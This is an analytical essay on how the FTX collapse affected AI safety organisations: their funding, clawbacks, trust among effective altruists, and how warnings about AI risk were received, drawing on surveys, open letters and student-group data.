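People on both sides of the dispute often wrote as if FTX had ruined effective altruism's reputation. Even if it did, the collapse could have hurt AI risk groups more or less than it hurt the movement. They could lose grants, the trust of effective altruists who supported them, and their standing with officials, engineers and the public. There are good records of the money and fairly good surveys of effective altruists, but hardly any evidence of what officials and engineers thought.

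### How much of the money went to AI safety

The largest total comes from a New York Times article, *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I.* (2022). The newspaper counted more than $530 million that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had given or promised to over 70 organisations connected with AI. A $500 million investment in Anthropic makes up about 94% of that sum. The other organisations shared roughly $30 million, less than half a million dollars each on average.

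Anthropic's money was also at much less risk than a charity's. A charity whose donor fails loses future payments and may have to return earlier ones. Anthropic had sold shares to FTX, so it could keep the cash while the shares passed to FTX's creditors.

Other totals from 2022 cover every cause, not just AI. They come from the Future Fund's June update, Kahn's *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (2022), and Fortune (2022).

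| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $132 million | 262 grants and investments by the Future Fund up to mid-June 2022, for all causes |
| $160 million | The Future Fund's pledges by mid-November 2022, for all causes |
| $190 million | Donations that the FTX Foundation and related non-profits said they had made, for all causes |
| More than $530 million | Money given or promised to AI organisations, including the investment in Anthropic |

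In June, the Future Fund classed 76 of its 262 grants and investments as AI. These were worth about $20 million, or 15% of the total. The fund had made more grants for AI than for anything else, but had given more money to effective altruism ($34 million) and to preventing and recovering from biological and other catastrophes ($30 million). If AI's share stayed the same, the $160 million pledged by November included about $24 million for AI.

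That is close to the roughly $30 million left in the New York Times count without Anthropic. Neither figure is exact, because the Future Fund's categories leave out AI work it paid for under other headings, and the newspaper's list included some organisations that did not focus on safety. Still, $20 million to $30 million is a reasonable estimate of what FTX gave or promised to AI safety, about a twentieth of the headline figure.

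Much of this money went out in small amounts. The fund had given more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars for projects they knew about. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, worth $11 million. One researcher received $42,600 for salary and computing, and more than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer projects, mostly in AI safety. So when the fund closed, some of those waiting for money were individuals with no reserves and no other donor.

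The fund had also been paying to interest people outside the movement in AI safety. It gave $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a Cornell mathematician, to work on alignment theory with students, and up to $490,000 for a nine-week course on machine learning and safety for as many as 100 students. It sponsored prizes at large machine learning conferences and promised AI Impacts up to $250,000 to repeat its 2016 survey of AI researchers. Manheim and others who wanted AI safety to move closer to ordinary machine learning lost a funder for this sort of work.

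The largest loss was money that AI safety groups had expected but nobody had yet promised. The fund had talked of giving away as much as $1 billion a year. If 15 percent of that had gone to AI, it would have come to $150 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving later spent on AI groups in a typical year. But the fund relied on continuing payments from FTX, and even an honest FTX might never have been able to pay that much.

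### How the estate could take money back

Groups that had already received their grants also risked having to return the money. US law lets a bankrupt company's estate reclaim some past payments for its creditors, which is known as a clawback. In general, the estate can reclaim money that the company paid in the two years before bankruptcy if the company was insolvent or was trying to cheat its creditors, and received nothing of similar value in return. A company gets nothing of similar value for a gift, so a charity can face a clawback even if it knew nothing about the fraud. The Future Fund had opened less than nine months before FTX went bankrupt, so all its grants fell within the two-year period.

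Some recipients decided to return money before anyone sued them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside and by 2024 had returned it to the estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

ARC called this a particularly straightforward decision, because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to replace the funding. It thought the moral question was harder for an organisation that had spent the money, especially on a project it would not otherwise have started. Such an organisation would have to repay FTX's creditors with donations that other people had given for its work.

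Bankman-Fried gave the Center for AI Safety $6.5 million in 2022, about five times ARC's grant. In autumn 2023, while he was on trial, FTX's new managers were looking at whether they could recover this money, according to Nover's GZERO Media column *Hard Numbers*. Their inquiry doesn't show that the estate had a good claim or that the centre had to repay the money. The centre was still operating in 2024, when it co-sponsored California's AI bill.

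The estate's efforts to recover money extended beyond AI groups. In September 2023, Stanford University agreed to return about $5.5 million in gifts from FTX-related entities, largely for preventing and studying pandemics. The agreement came just after the estate sued Bankman-Fried's parents, who had both taught at Stanford's law school, Fortune (2023) reported.

The possibility of clawbacks could hurt even a group that never repaid anything. While a claim was possible, a cautious charity had to hold money in reserve and pay for legal advice, and new donors might worry that their gifts would end up with FTX's creditors. Nobody has totaled this harm across the field. It also lasted a long time. ARC decided in 2022 to give up a grant but did not return it until 2024.

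### The sale of the Anthropic shares

FTX's shares in Anthropic rose in value while the estate held them. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, FTX had paid $500 million for the shares and owned about 7.8% of the company when the bankruptcy court approved a sale in February 2024. A group of customers had objected to the sale until FTX reached a compromise with them.

In March the estate filed to sell most of its Anthropic stake for $884 million, according to court documents cited in Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. A company associated with Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, agreed to pay nearly $500 million. Jane Street, a trading firm, would pay nearly $100 million, and funds managed by Fidelity would pay $44 million. The Ford Foundation was another buyer, according to Unchained (2024), which quoted an investor's estimate that the sale covered two-thirds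 of the stake. On that estimate, FTX had paid about $333 million for these shares, and they sold for more than two and a half times as much.

The FTX estate planned to repay creditors with the proceeds from its Anthropic shares, so AI safety groups gained nothing from the shares' rise in value. Livewire Markets' *Jailed crypto kingpin SBF invested $500m in AI startup Anthropic* roughly estimates that the original stake would have been worth almost $15 billion by 2025. If FTX had been solvent and Bankman-Fried had kept his promise to give his fortune away, this investment alone could have funded far more AI safety research than all the Future Fund's grants. But he bought the shares while his companies were misusing customers' money, and those customers had a better claim to the gain than any charity did.

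### Trust among effective altruists

The best evidence on trust comes from *FTX Community Response Survey Results* by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that regularly surveys effective altruists. The organisation was already running its 2022 survey when FTX failed, and in December it added questions about the crisis in collaboration with CEA. The 1,312 people who answered them rated their current satisfaction with the community out of ten, and how satisfied they remembered being at the start of November. The average fell by 0.54 points between the two ratings, and the median fell from 8 to 7.

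The half-point fall is larger than it sounds, because most people in such surveys give fairly high ratings and averages rarely move far. Among the 951 people who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied after the collapse, 53% were equally satisfied and 4% were more satisfied. If each unchanged rating counts as half, the chance that someone was more satisfied before the collapse was about 69% (42.7% + 53.2% ÷ 2), compared with 50% if there had been no overall change. This corresponds to a fall of about 0.7 standard deviations, which researchers often call a medium effect.

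The respondents' answers to other questions show where they placed the blame.

| Answer in December 2022 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The crisis gave me concerns about central organisations, such as CEA, Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours | 58% |
| The crisis gave me concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| The crisis gave me concerns about the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
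| The crisis gave me concerns about the movement's principles or philosophy | 25% |
| I am less likely to associate myself with effective altruism publicly | 38% |
| I want the community to look very different | 39% |
| I have lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures or leaders | 31% |

Members were more than twice as likely to have new doubts about the central organisations as about the philosophy. Large majorities still tended to trust Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours and CEA, with Open Philanthropy trusted most and CEA least.

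In the survey, people who gave higher priority to longtermist causes expressed less concern on every question about the crisis and were less inclined to distance themselves from the movement. People who favoured causes such as global poverty were more concerned. The survey grouped AI risk with biosecurity, nuclear security and existential risk in general, so the results for people who cared about AI can't be separated out. But there is no sign in the results that supporters of AI safety lost more trust than others, even though their causes had received much of Bankman-Fried's money.

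The sample overrepresented highly engaged members, who worried more about the central organisations and their leaders than others did. Only 1,012 of the 3,567 people who completed the main survey agreed to answer the extra questions, and another 300 answered them separately. Unhappy members may have been especially keen to reply, or they may already have left.

The December 2022 survey came before reports that leading effective altruists had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried, which gave members new reasons for distrust. The same researchers ran a smaller survey of 398 people between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, compared with 6.99 a year earlier, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. Trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had also fallen slightly.

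The second survey also shows a problem with relying on memory. Respondents whom the researchers could match to their answers from the year before remembered their satisfaction just after the collapse as 6.9, but they had rated it 7.4 at the time. They may have been thinking of a later, worse moment, or they may have misremembered. The difference is about as large as the fall in the first survey, which also relied on memory, though over weeks rather than a year. The main survey provides some independent support for a fall, because it opened before FTX failed and its ratings dropped afterwards at every level of engagement.

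By the end of 2023, FTX was one complaint among several. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 13% named FTX as a very important one and 16% named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. These answers fit MacAskill's fear that AI safety would crowd out everything else at least as well as they fit the idea that FTX had wrecked the movement.

### What people did after the collapse

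After FTX failed, 31% of respondents to the second survey stopped referring to "EA" but still promoted its projects or ideas, a habit that Reardon later criticized. Only 6% had permanently stopped promoting effective altruism, 4% had stopped working on any of its projects and 3% had stopped donating. These figures are probably too low, because people who had left the movement were unlikely to answer.

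Records of what people did are useful here because they don't depend on who answers a survey. In October 2023 a forum contributor compared public figures from before and after the collapse:

- The movement's newsletter had gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse. From December 2022 to September 2023 it lost an average of 153 a month.
- New Giving What We Can pledges fell by about 70%.
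- The number of people donating each month through EA Funds, which collects money for several causes, had grown every year since 2017. In 2023 it fell below the previous year's level, by about 10% at first and about 20% by September.

Some of these comparisons exaggerate the effect of FTX's collapse. MacAskill's book had brought the movement unusual publicity in the months before the collapse, and FTX's money had paid for some of the movement's outreach. A newsletter might therefore stop growing because readers were disgusted or because nobody was advertising it. Other scandals in early 2023 may also have driven people away.

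The figures 80,000 Hours released looked much better. Visits to its website, new newsletter subscriptions and applications for careers advice dipped in the first half of 2023 but showed no sign of a large or lasting effect. Because 80,000 Hours was directing many of its readers towards AI, these figures suggest that the flow of people into AI safety held up better than enthusiasm for the movement as a whole. However, 80,000 Hours also had the largest outreach team of any effective altruist organisation, which may explain some of the difference.

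Fundraisers gave a similar impression. One informal guess, based on charities linked to Effective Ventures, was that the collapse had hardly affected fundraising for particular causes, apart from the loss of FTX's own money, but had mildly to moderately hurt fundraising to build the effective altruism community. A few large donors reportedly became more cautious, while others deliberately gave more to fill the gap. These are anecdotes, but they fit Open Philanthropy's decision in 2023 to spend more of its recruitment money on specific causes.

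### Most people had never heard of the movement

Most university students surveyed by Rethink Priorities from November 2022 to February 2023 had never heard of effective altruism, so the FTX collapse could not have damaged its reputation among them. Of the 233 who had, only 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what effective altruism meant or where they had heard of it. In May 2023, organisers of university groups rated their worry about how their campuses saw them at 3.8 out of 10 on average. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

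In surveys of American adults before and after the collapse, awareness of effective altruism stayed low, and only about 1% of the people who knew of it mentioned FTX. Those who knew of the movement still viewed it favourably on average, perhaps more so than before. But people who had heard of both effective altruism and FTX liked the movement less, by about 1.5 standard deviations. That is a very large difference, though the estimate is uncertain because so few people had heard of both. People who follow financial scandals may also have disliked the movement already.

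The questions probably missed some of the damage. Someone who is asked where they first heard of effective altruism may name a friend or a podcast without mentioning that Bankman-Fried made them think less of it. One reader of the results suggested asking instead what concerns, if any, people had about the movement.

The bigger gap in the evidence concerns the machine learning researchers, technology executives and government staff whom AI safety groups most needed to persuade. They were far more likely than students to know who had funded the field. The people who compiled the survey results had heard that people in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX and found this plausible, but had no survey of that group. Berger's working group rated the damage to the movement's brand at 4.5 out of 10 on average, but its members were insiders.

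None of these surveys asked the same people about effective altruism and AI risk before and after FTX failed, so they can't show whether opinions of the two moved together. The collapse is unlikely to have had a strong direct effect on most of the public, because people who had never heard of effective altruism had no reason to connect a cryptocurrency fraud with warnings about AI. It could still have had an indirect effect if journalists or officials who knew of the connection gave those warnings less weight.

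### Kahn's forecast and the release of ChatGPT

Days after the collapse, Kahn wrote in the *Fortune* newsletter of 15 November 2022 that the scandal could leave AI safety with much less money, and that disillusionment with effective altruism could put talented students off the field.

He described the existing split between AI safety and AI ethics researchers as "increasingly entrenched and bitter". Most prominent AI safety researchers were white men, while AI ethics probably had more women and people of colour than other areas of AI research. Many AI ethicists would have been content to see AI safety lose money and recruits.

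Kahn had some sympathy with them, since he doubted that an AI able to threaten civilisation was close. But he thought the two fields should not be opposed, because both try to make a system do what people want and avoid what they don't want. Research on stopping AI from being racist, he argued, ought to help at least somewhat with stopping it from killing people. The split he described existed before FTX collapsed. The collapse gave one side a new reason to distrust the other, whose funding it also threatened.

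His first prediction came true for the groups that had relied on the Future Fund, though other donors stayed. The evidence for his second is weak. Figures from 80,000 Hours show that interest dipped but did not collapse, and Manheim thought the field was growing quickly in 2023.

Neither result isolates FTX's effect on AI safety, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Millions of people could now see what a language model could do, and warnings about more powerful systems became easier to take seriously. A rise in concern about AI therefore shows only that the upward pressures were stronger than the downward ones. If, to use invented numbers, the share of people worried about AI rose by 10 percentage points over the following year, ChatGPT might have added 10 points while FTX had no effect, or ChatGPT might have added 15 while FTX took away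 5.

The same problem affects the movement's own figures. One reader of the October 2023 comparison argued that they were worse than they looked, because the surge of interest in AI risk after September 2022 should have made effective altruism grow faster than usual. Even flat numbers would have meant that something was holding it back. That is a good reason to suspect real damage. But the surge could also have lowered the figures, independently of FTX, if people who would once have found AI safety through effective altruism now went straight to it and never took a giving pledge or subscribed to the movement's newsletter.

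Monthly totals can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require interviewing the same researchers and officials repeatedly, starting before November 2022, about whether they knew of FTX's link to effective altruism and how seriously they took AI risk. If concern about AI had risen less among those who knew of the link than among similar people who didn't, that would be evidence that Bankman-Fried's fraud had made warnings about AI less credible.

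## Whether independent institutions and spokespeople changed how AI risk was received

Manheim, HausdorffSpace and others who wanted AI safety to leave effective altruism also expected engineers, officials and the public to take warnings about AI more seriously if they came from people outside the movement. Two public statements in 2023 offer an early test of this. In March the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, and critics called it longtermist within days. Nine weeks later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about extinction, with Hinton and Bengio as its leading signatories, and the first complaints were mostly not about longtermism. Independent spokespeople may not explain the difference, since Bengio had signed both statements and the Center for AI Safety had taken far more money from the movement than FLI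 had.

### The March letter

FLI's open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, according to the text quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the heads of several non-profits, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, according to Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Musk signed it, and FLI soon counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories.

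Most of FLI's money did not come from effective altruism's main funders. Musk paid for its first research grants soon after it began in 2014, and Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists the programmer Vitalik Buterin as its biggest donor by far, after a large gift in 2021. FLI did have some links with the movement. Tallinn has always sat on its board, and EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, a small sum for an organisation that spent $46 million in 2025.

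The best-known reply came on 31 March from the four researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models that had led to Gebru's departure from Google. FLI's letter had cited the paper. In DAIR (2023), Gebru and her co-authors called FLI "a longtermist organization" and longtermism "a dangerous ideology". They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated text and images, but thought talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from exploited workers, the mass taking of data, and a few companies' growing power.

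One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited FLI's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The charge also reached people who had probably never heard of longtermism. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that many experts had pointed out that many of the campaign's backers held longtermist views.

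Signatures from famous scientists outside the movement did not protect FLI from this charge. Gebru and her co-authors named Bengio in their first paragraph and wrote that they were "dismayed" by how many computing professionals had signed. They took the signatures as evidence that longtermism was spreading. A separatist would have expected the same signatures to show that people could worry about AI without being longtermists.

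Some signatures on FLI's open letter were fake, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. FLI said that people had shared the letter online earlier than planned and that someone had added names maliciously.

Politicians reacted more favourably than the researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots". In April, members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act answered FLI in an open letter of their own. They rejected some of its "more alarmist statements" but agreed with its core message that powerful AI called for significant political action, according to Business Recorder's *EU lawmakers call for summit to control ‘very powerful’ AI systems*. Their letter, published as European Parliament (2023), noted that the Act dealt with specific high-risk uses of AI and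 said they also wanted rules for powerful general-purpose systems. FLI was not the only influence on them, because they also said that rapid progress in AI had made them reconsider their work. But the longtermist label did not stop them from taking the warning seriously.

### The May statement

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and Bengio first, followed by Altman and Hassabis. Amodei, Russell and a former president of Estonia also signed. The centre confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the fake signatures that had embarrassed FLI.

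The centre depended much more on effective altruist donors than FLI did. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, the month FTX failed. *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, lists another $4.03 million in April 2023, a month before the statement. Not counting Bankman-Fried's $6.5 million, the two grants total almost five times what the forum's page lists for FLI.

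In the first days, however, the press focused more on the companies than on these donors. Roose's New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported that the warning came from people building the technology. The Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The newsletter post *Extinction risk* noted that few chief executives were volunteering to slow down, and pointed readers to an article that treated the statement as possible misdirection.

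Complaints about the movement resumed within weeks, when Andreessen published his essay about an AI risk cult and named Bankman-Fried among the cult's donors. When the centre co-sponsored California's AI bill in 2024, opponents made its ties to effective altruist donors a central part of their case against the bill.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. But a day after the statement, *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government's approach as light-touch and "pro-innovation". In Washington, the White House press secretary answered a question about AI risk differently in May than in March, which *Extinction risk* took as a sign that governments had become more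 serious about the subject.

### Why the comparison is confounded

The two statements differed in many ways that could affect how people received them. FLI wanted companies to stop lucrative work, while the Center for AI Safety asked only, in a single sentence, that people treat the risk of extinction as a priority. Signing that sentence required no specific action, so Altman could sign it and go on training new models. FLI's letter was also much longer, which gave critics more to attack. For example, Gebru and her co-authors objected to a footnote that listed eugenics among technologies with only "potentially catastrophic" effects.

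The timing differed as well. Hinton left Google and began warning about AI in the weeks between the two statements, and Altman testified before a Senate committee on 16 May. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). Sunak's reply to the statement six days later may therefore have owed more to that meeting than to Hinton and Bengio. The March letter had probably also made the idea more familiar. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) called the May statement "yet another warning" and reminded readers of the earlier one.

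The sponsors' funding does not explain the difference either. If critics had been reacting to effective altruist money, they should have complained more about the Center for AI Safety than about FLI. They may not have known who funded the centre, which was new, whereas FLI had campaigned for years. If so, the centre benefited from being less well known, and would lose that advantage once critics looked up its grants.

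The biggest difference between the two statements may be that only one contained a specific demand. Opponents brought up effective altruism when arguing against a proposed pause in 2023, a proposed law in 2024 and a proposed slowdown in 2026. They brought it up less against the other statement, a single sentence with no specific demand. People who stand to lose from a proposal have a reason to investigate its backers. This doesn't explain the criticism from the researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", who wanted AI companies regulated and had nothing to lose from a pause. But it suggests that new spokespeople will help least when advocates most need protection, which is when their proposals would impose large losses on others.

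### How the public rates the labels

Experiments on wording avoid some of these problems because researchers control what people see. Rethink Priorities ran three such studies of the movement's names and causes, funded through the platform Manifund and by Open Philanthropy, which recommended a grant of $88,240. In the most relevant study, about 1,200 British adults read the names and short descriptions of several ideas and rated each from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). The researchers also estimated how often someone would prefer AI safety to another item, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

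| Item | Average rating | Estimated chance that someone prefers AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | Not applicable |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

"Effective altruism" did about as well as "effective giving". So the British public seems to like AI safety a little more than effective altruism and much more than longtermism. This fits the separatists' advice to talk about AI safety directly, though it suggests that the word "longtermism" was a bigger problem for them than the movement's name. Forecasters on the prediction site Manifold had given a 72% chance that "effective giving" would beat AI safety, the opposite of what happened.

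However, the researchers had described AI safety in very mild terms. Their wording, given in one of the Manifold questions, *Would UK respondents like “effective altruism” or “Global catastrophic risk reduction” more?*, presented it as making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and did not mention extinction. Hardly anyone opposes making a technology safe, so a rating of 6 is weak evidence of how people respond to the claim that AI could kill everyone.

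In another of the studies, with about 1,400 American adults, the researchers randomly showed some people a moderate description of a given cause and others a more controversial one. The controversial description of AI work said that AI "could threaten the extinction of humanity". People generally liked the controversial versions less, though the gap varied a lot by cause and almost disappeared for climate change and pandemics. A group that drops the movement's name but keeps warning about extinction may therefore lose part of the advantage shown in the table.

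The remaining study tested names and ideas separately on about 2,100 American adults. Roughly 700 saw only the names, another 700 saw only the descriptions, and the rest saw both. Most names did worse on their own, mainly because people who didn't know what they meant gave neutral ratings. "Longtermism" did badly in all three groups, so a new name would not help much, because people also disliked the idea, at least as the researchers described it.

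The American studies also found that Democrats tended to like every cause more than Republicans did, including causes described without mentioning effective altruism. Some of the right's resistance to AI safety might therefore remain even if nobody had heard of the movement.

Rethink Priorities warned against relying too much on these pilot studies. Each British respondent rated every item, which makes people compare the items, whereas outside a survey they usually encounter one name at a time. Later experiments suggest that small changes in wording often matter little. Moss (2025) reported in *Framing EA* that using different nouns for effective altruism had only a small effect, although taglines with "doing good better" got less support than those about doing "the most good". None of these studies identified a speaker, so they test the separatists' advice about names but not their prediction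 about spokespeople.

### Student groups at MIT and Harvard

Universities with both AI safety and effective altruism student groups provide evidence about what people do, rather than what they say they like. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), by an organiser who had helped set up MIT's AI safety group, reports that AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications that year as effective altruism programmes. The two had made similar efforts to attract students. The gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen winners and top performers of international competitions, along with students with significant research experience, took part in AI safety activities, while very few took part in effective altruism ones. The organiser thought that Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen roughly the same pattern, with slightly smaller ratios.

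Professors and graduate students were also more willing to deal with the AI safety groups. A commenter at Carnegie Mellon University reported strong interest in AI safety there and little overlap between the people who came to AI safety events and those who came to effective altruism events. This supports Nash's suspicion that effective altruism had been failing to reach people who would care about AI.

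The organiser called these results "experimental data", but nobody assigned students to groups at random. MIT has an unusual number of students who enjoy machine learning, and they had an obvious reason to apply for a course on AI. The courses also taught useful career skills. ChatGPT came out midway through the same academic year, so an AI course might have attracted many students whatever the organisers believed. The person comparing the groups had also spent the year building one of them, and had only one year of results for it.

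Applications are also a poor measure of whether students accepted the warnings. In an invented example, 500 students apply to an AI safety programme and 100 to an effective altruism programme. If 4% of the first group and 20% of the second are still working to reduce AI risk five years later, each programme has produced 20 people. Several commenters knew of people who had gone through AI safety training and then taken or applied for jobs making AI more powerful. The organiser expected that many of the people who would matter most had come in through effective altruism and would not have joined an AI safety group at first.

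FTX probably explains little of the gap. The organiser found that the scandals hurt the movement's standing among top students much less than expected, and that most of these students saw FTX's failure as an example of "crypto being crazy/fake". The comparison is fairly good evidence that an AI group attracts more engineers than a group devoted to doing good, but it does not show that those engineers were avoiding effective altruism because of its reputation.

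### The 2026 letter and the case for a broader base

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" when it launched in July 2026. They differed sharply from the usual picture of a donor-funded AI safety campaigner, since their employers paid them to build the technology. Some may have been effective altruists, but most of the signatories' income depended on AI companies doing well, which makes it harder to accuse them of raising the alarm for money.

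In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi took the response as strong evidence that there was more support than people had thought, and credited the response largely to the letter's wording. The letter called for preparations to make later intervention possible, not for immediate intervention. It said "pacing" where earlier campaigners had said "pause" or "shutdown", and it did not spell out the full danger to human life. Employees could therefore sign it without believing that AI was likely to kill everyone.

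The letter is another confounded test because its organisers, like the Center for AI Safety in 2023, combined credible signatories with a modest request, so nobody can tell which of the two won it support. The number of signatures also measures how employees felt, not how officials or the public received the warning. Amodei used the same language of pacing in his September essay, which may show that the letter influenced people inside the industry, but his company's leaders had already discussed these risks for years. The Stanford Review soon brought the old charge against the letter too, tracing it to effective altruism through one non-profit leader's past jobs.

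By April 2026, some advocates had concluded that respected insiders were not enough. That month, in an article on the field's need for "normies", Transformer argued that AI safety should recruit people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. It considered the public's views of AI safety and effective altruism "very hard to disentangle". A former Biden administration official had told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil", while people in Silicon Valley placed them just to the right of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading progressive. This is only one anonymous official's account, but it describes a policy audience that the surveys missed. Outside that audience, most people respond with "Who are you guys?", according to Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety.

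On this view, AI safety needs parents, workers and voters as spokespeople, because politicians respond more to organised constituents than to experts. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thought protests about extinction would never draw hundreds of people, but protests about jobs and children might. FLI had already moved in this direction in 2025, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included religious leaders, politicians from left and right, and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

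Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objected that a popular movement might drop existential risk, the concern it was supposed to promote. In a 2025 poll that *Transformer* cites, people ranked existential risk last among their worries about AI, so a coalition that follows its members' priorities could end up campaigning for child safety laws and limits on data centres. Leicht thought that AI safety's best assets were its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

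New spokespeople can also cause scandals. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. He had come to AI risk through an article by Yudkowsky, not through effective altruism. The centre parted with him a little over two weeks later, after listeners found podcast clips in which he said that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said that he regretted the language.

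*Transformer* admits that there are "no hard numbers" showing that a broader movement would make AI laws easier to pass, because nobody has yet built one. Singh complained that people in AI safety rarely act without proof, which in this case they can get only by trying to build such a movement.

### What a clean test would look like

Researchers have come close to testing the prediction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, who gave their views on AI risk before and after the discussion. The survey can show whether they changed their minds, but not whether other speakers would have persuaded them more, because everyone heard the same ones.

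*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts. One text was by Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one by Aschenbrenner, who had worked for the FTX Future Fund. The fourth, a WIRED article that did not discuss existential risk, was the baseline. Random assignment avoids the self-selection that affects the student groups. But Russell and Aschenbrenner made different arguments in different styles, so if experts found one more convincing, the reason could be the author or the text.

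A clean test would show every reader the same text and vary only what they learn about its source. The May 2023 statement on AI risk would suit this well, because researchers could truthfully describe its source in several ways. One group would read only the statement. A second would also learn that Hinton and Bengio had signed it, a third that its sponsor had received millions of dollars from effective altruist donors, and a fourth would learn both facts. If learning about the donations lowered readers' belief in the warning, but not when they also knew about Hinton and Bengio, independent spokespeople would have protected its credibility. A fifth group could learn that Bankman-Fried was one of the donors, to separate the effect of FTX from that of the movement.

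Readers would then say how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and whether they supported particular laws, since they may like a spokesperson without believing what that person says. The researchers should also repeat the test with a more demanding request, such as a six-month pause, in case the sponsor matters only when people have something to lose. They would also have to ask readers whether they had already heard of effective altruism, because most people don't know what "effective altruist donors" means.

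The sample would need to be large. Suppose half of readers accept the warning when they know nothing about its sponsor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45%, by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group, or about 385 to detect a fall to 40%. Surveys of the public can reach this size. Rethink Priorities questioned about 5,600 American adults in early 2025 for a project that tracks attitudes to effective altruism. Recruiting hundreds of congressional staff or senior engineers for each group would be much harder, but the separatists' prediction is mainly about people like them.

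## Whether organisations can leave the association behind

Some organisations have changed their names, their focus or what they tell the public about effective altruism. Anthropic's leaders say they are not effective altruists. Open Philanthropy took a new name in 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AI, and some local groups dropped the movement's name but kept its causes. Their reasons differed and did not necessarily include reputation. In 2026, opponents were still calling several of them effective altruist.

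### What Anthropic's leaders say

In March 2025 WIRED quoted Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, as saying, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism. I don't identify with that terminology." Her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps to shape Claude's character, told the magazine that she had come across some effective altruists at Anthropic, but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization".

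Daniela Amodei later gave another interviewer a more careful answer, comparing the relationship to that of people who agree with parts of a political ideology but have no political affiliation. Her brother Dario told the New York Times in 2023 that he was sympathetic to the movement's ideas, and by October 2026 he was saying he was not part of it, according to The Standard. When the White House memo of September 2026 described the Amodeis as builders of the movement's network, Curi and Caputo contrasted that description with these earlier denials and wrote that Anthropic "has been working to distance itself from effective altruism".

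Dario Amodei still follows the movement's central practice of giving away a lot of money. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that wealthy people have an obligation to help with the economic disruption AI may cause, and criticized those in the technology industry who think philanthropy is always fraudulent or useless. According to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*, he also mentioned the co-founders' pledge and said that staff had promised shares worth billions, which the company would match. His examples of successful giving were the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's programme against HIV abroad. Both are older than effective altruism, so he could praise what effective altruists do without mentioning them.

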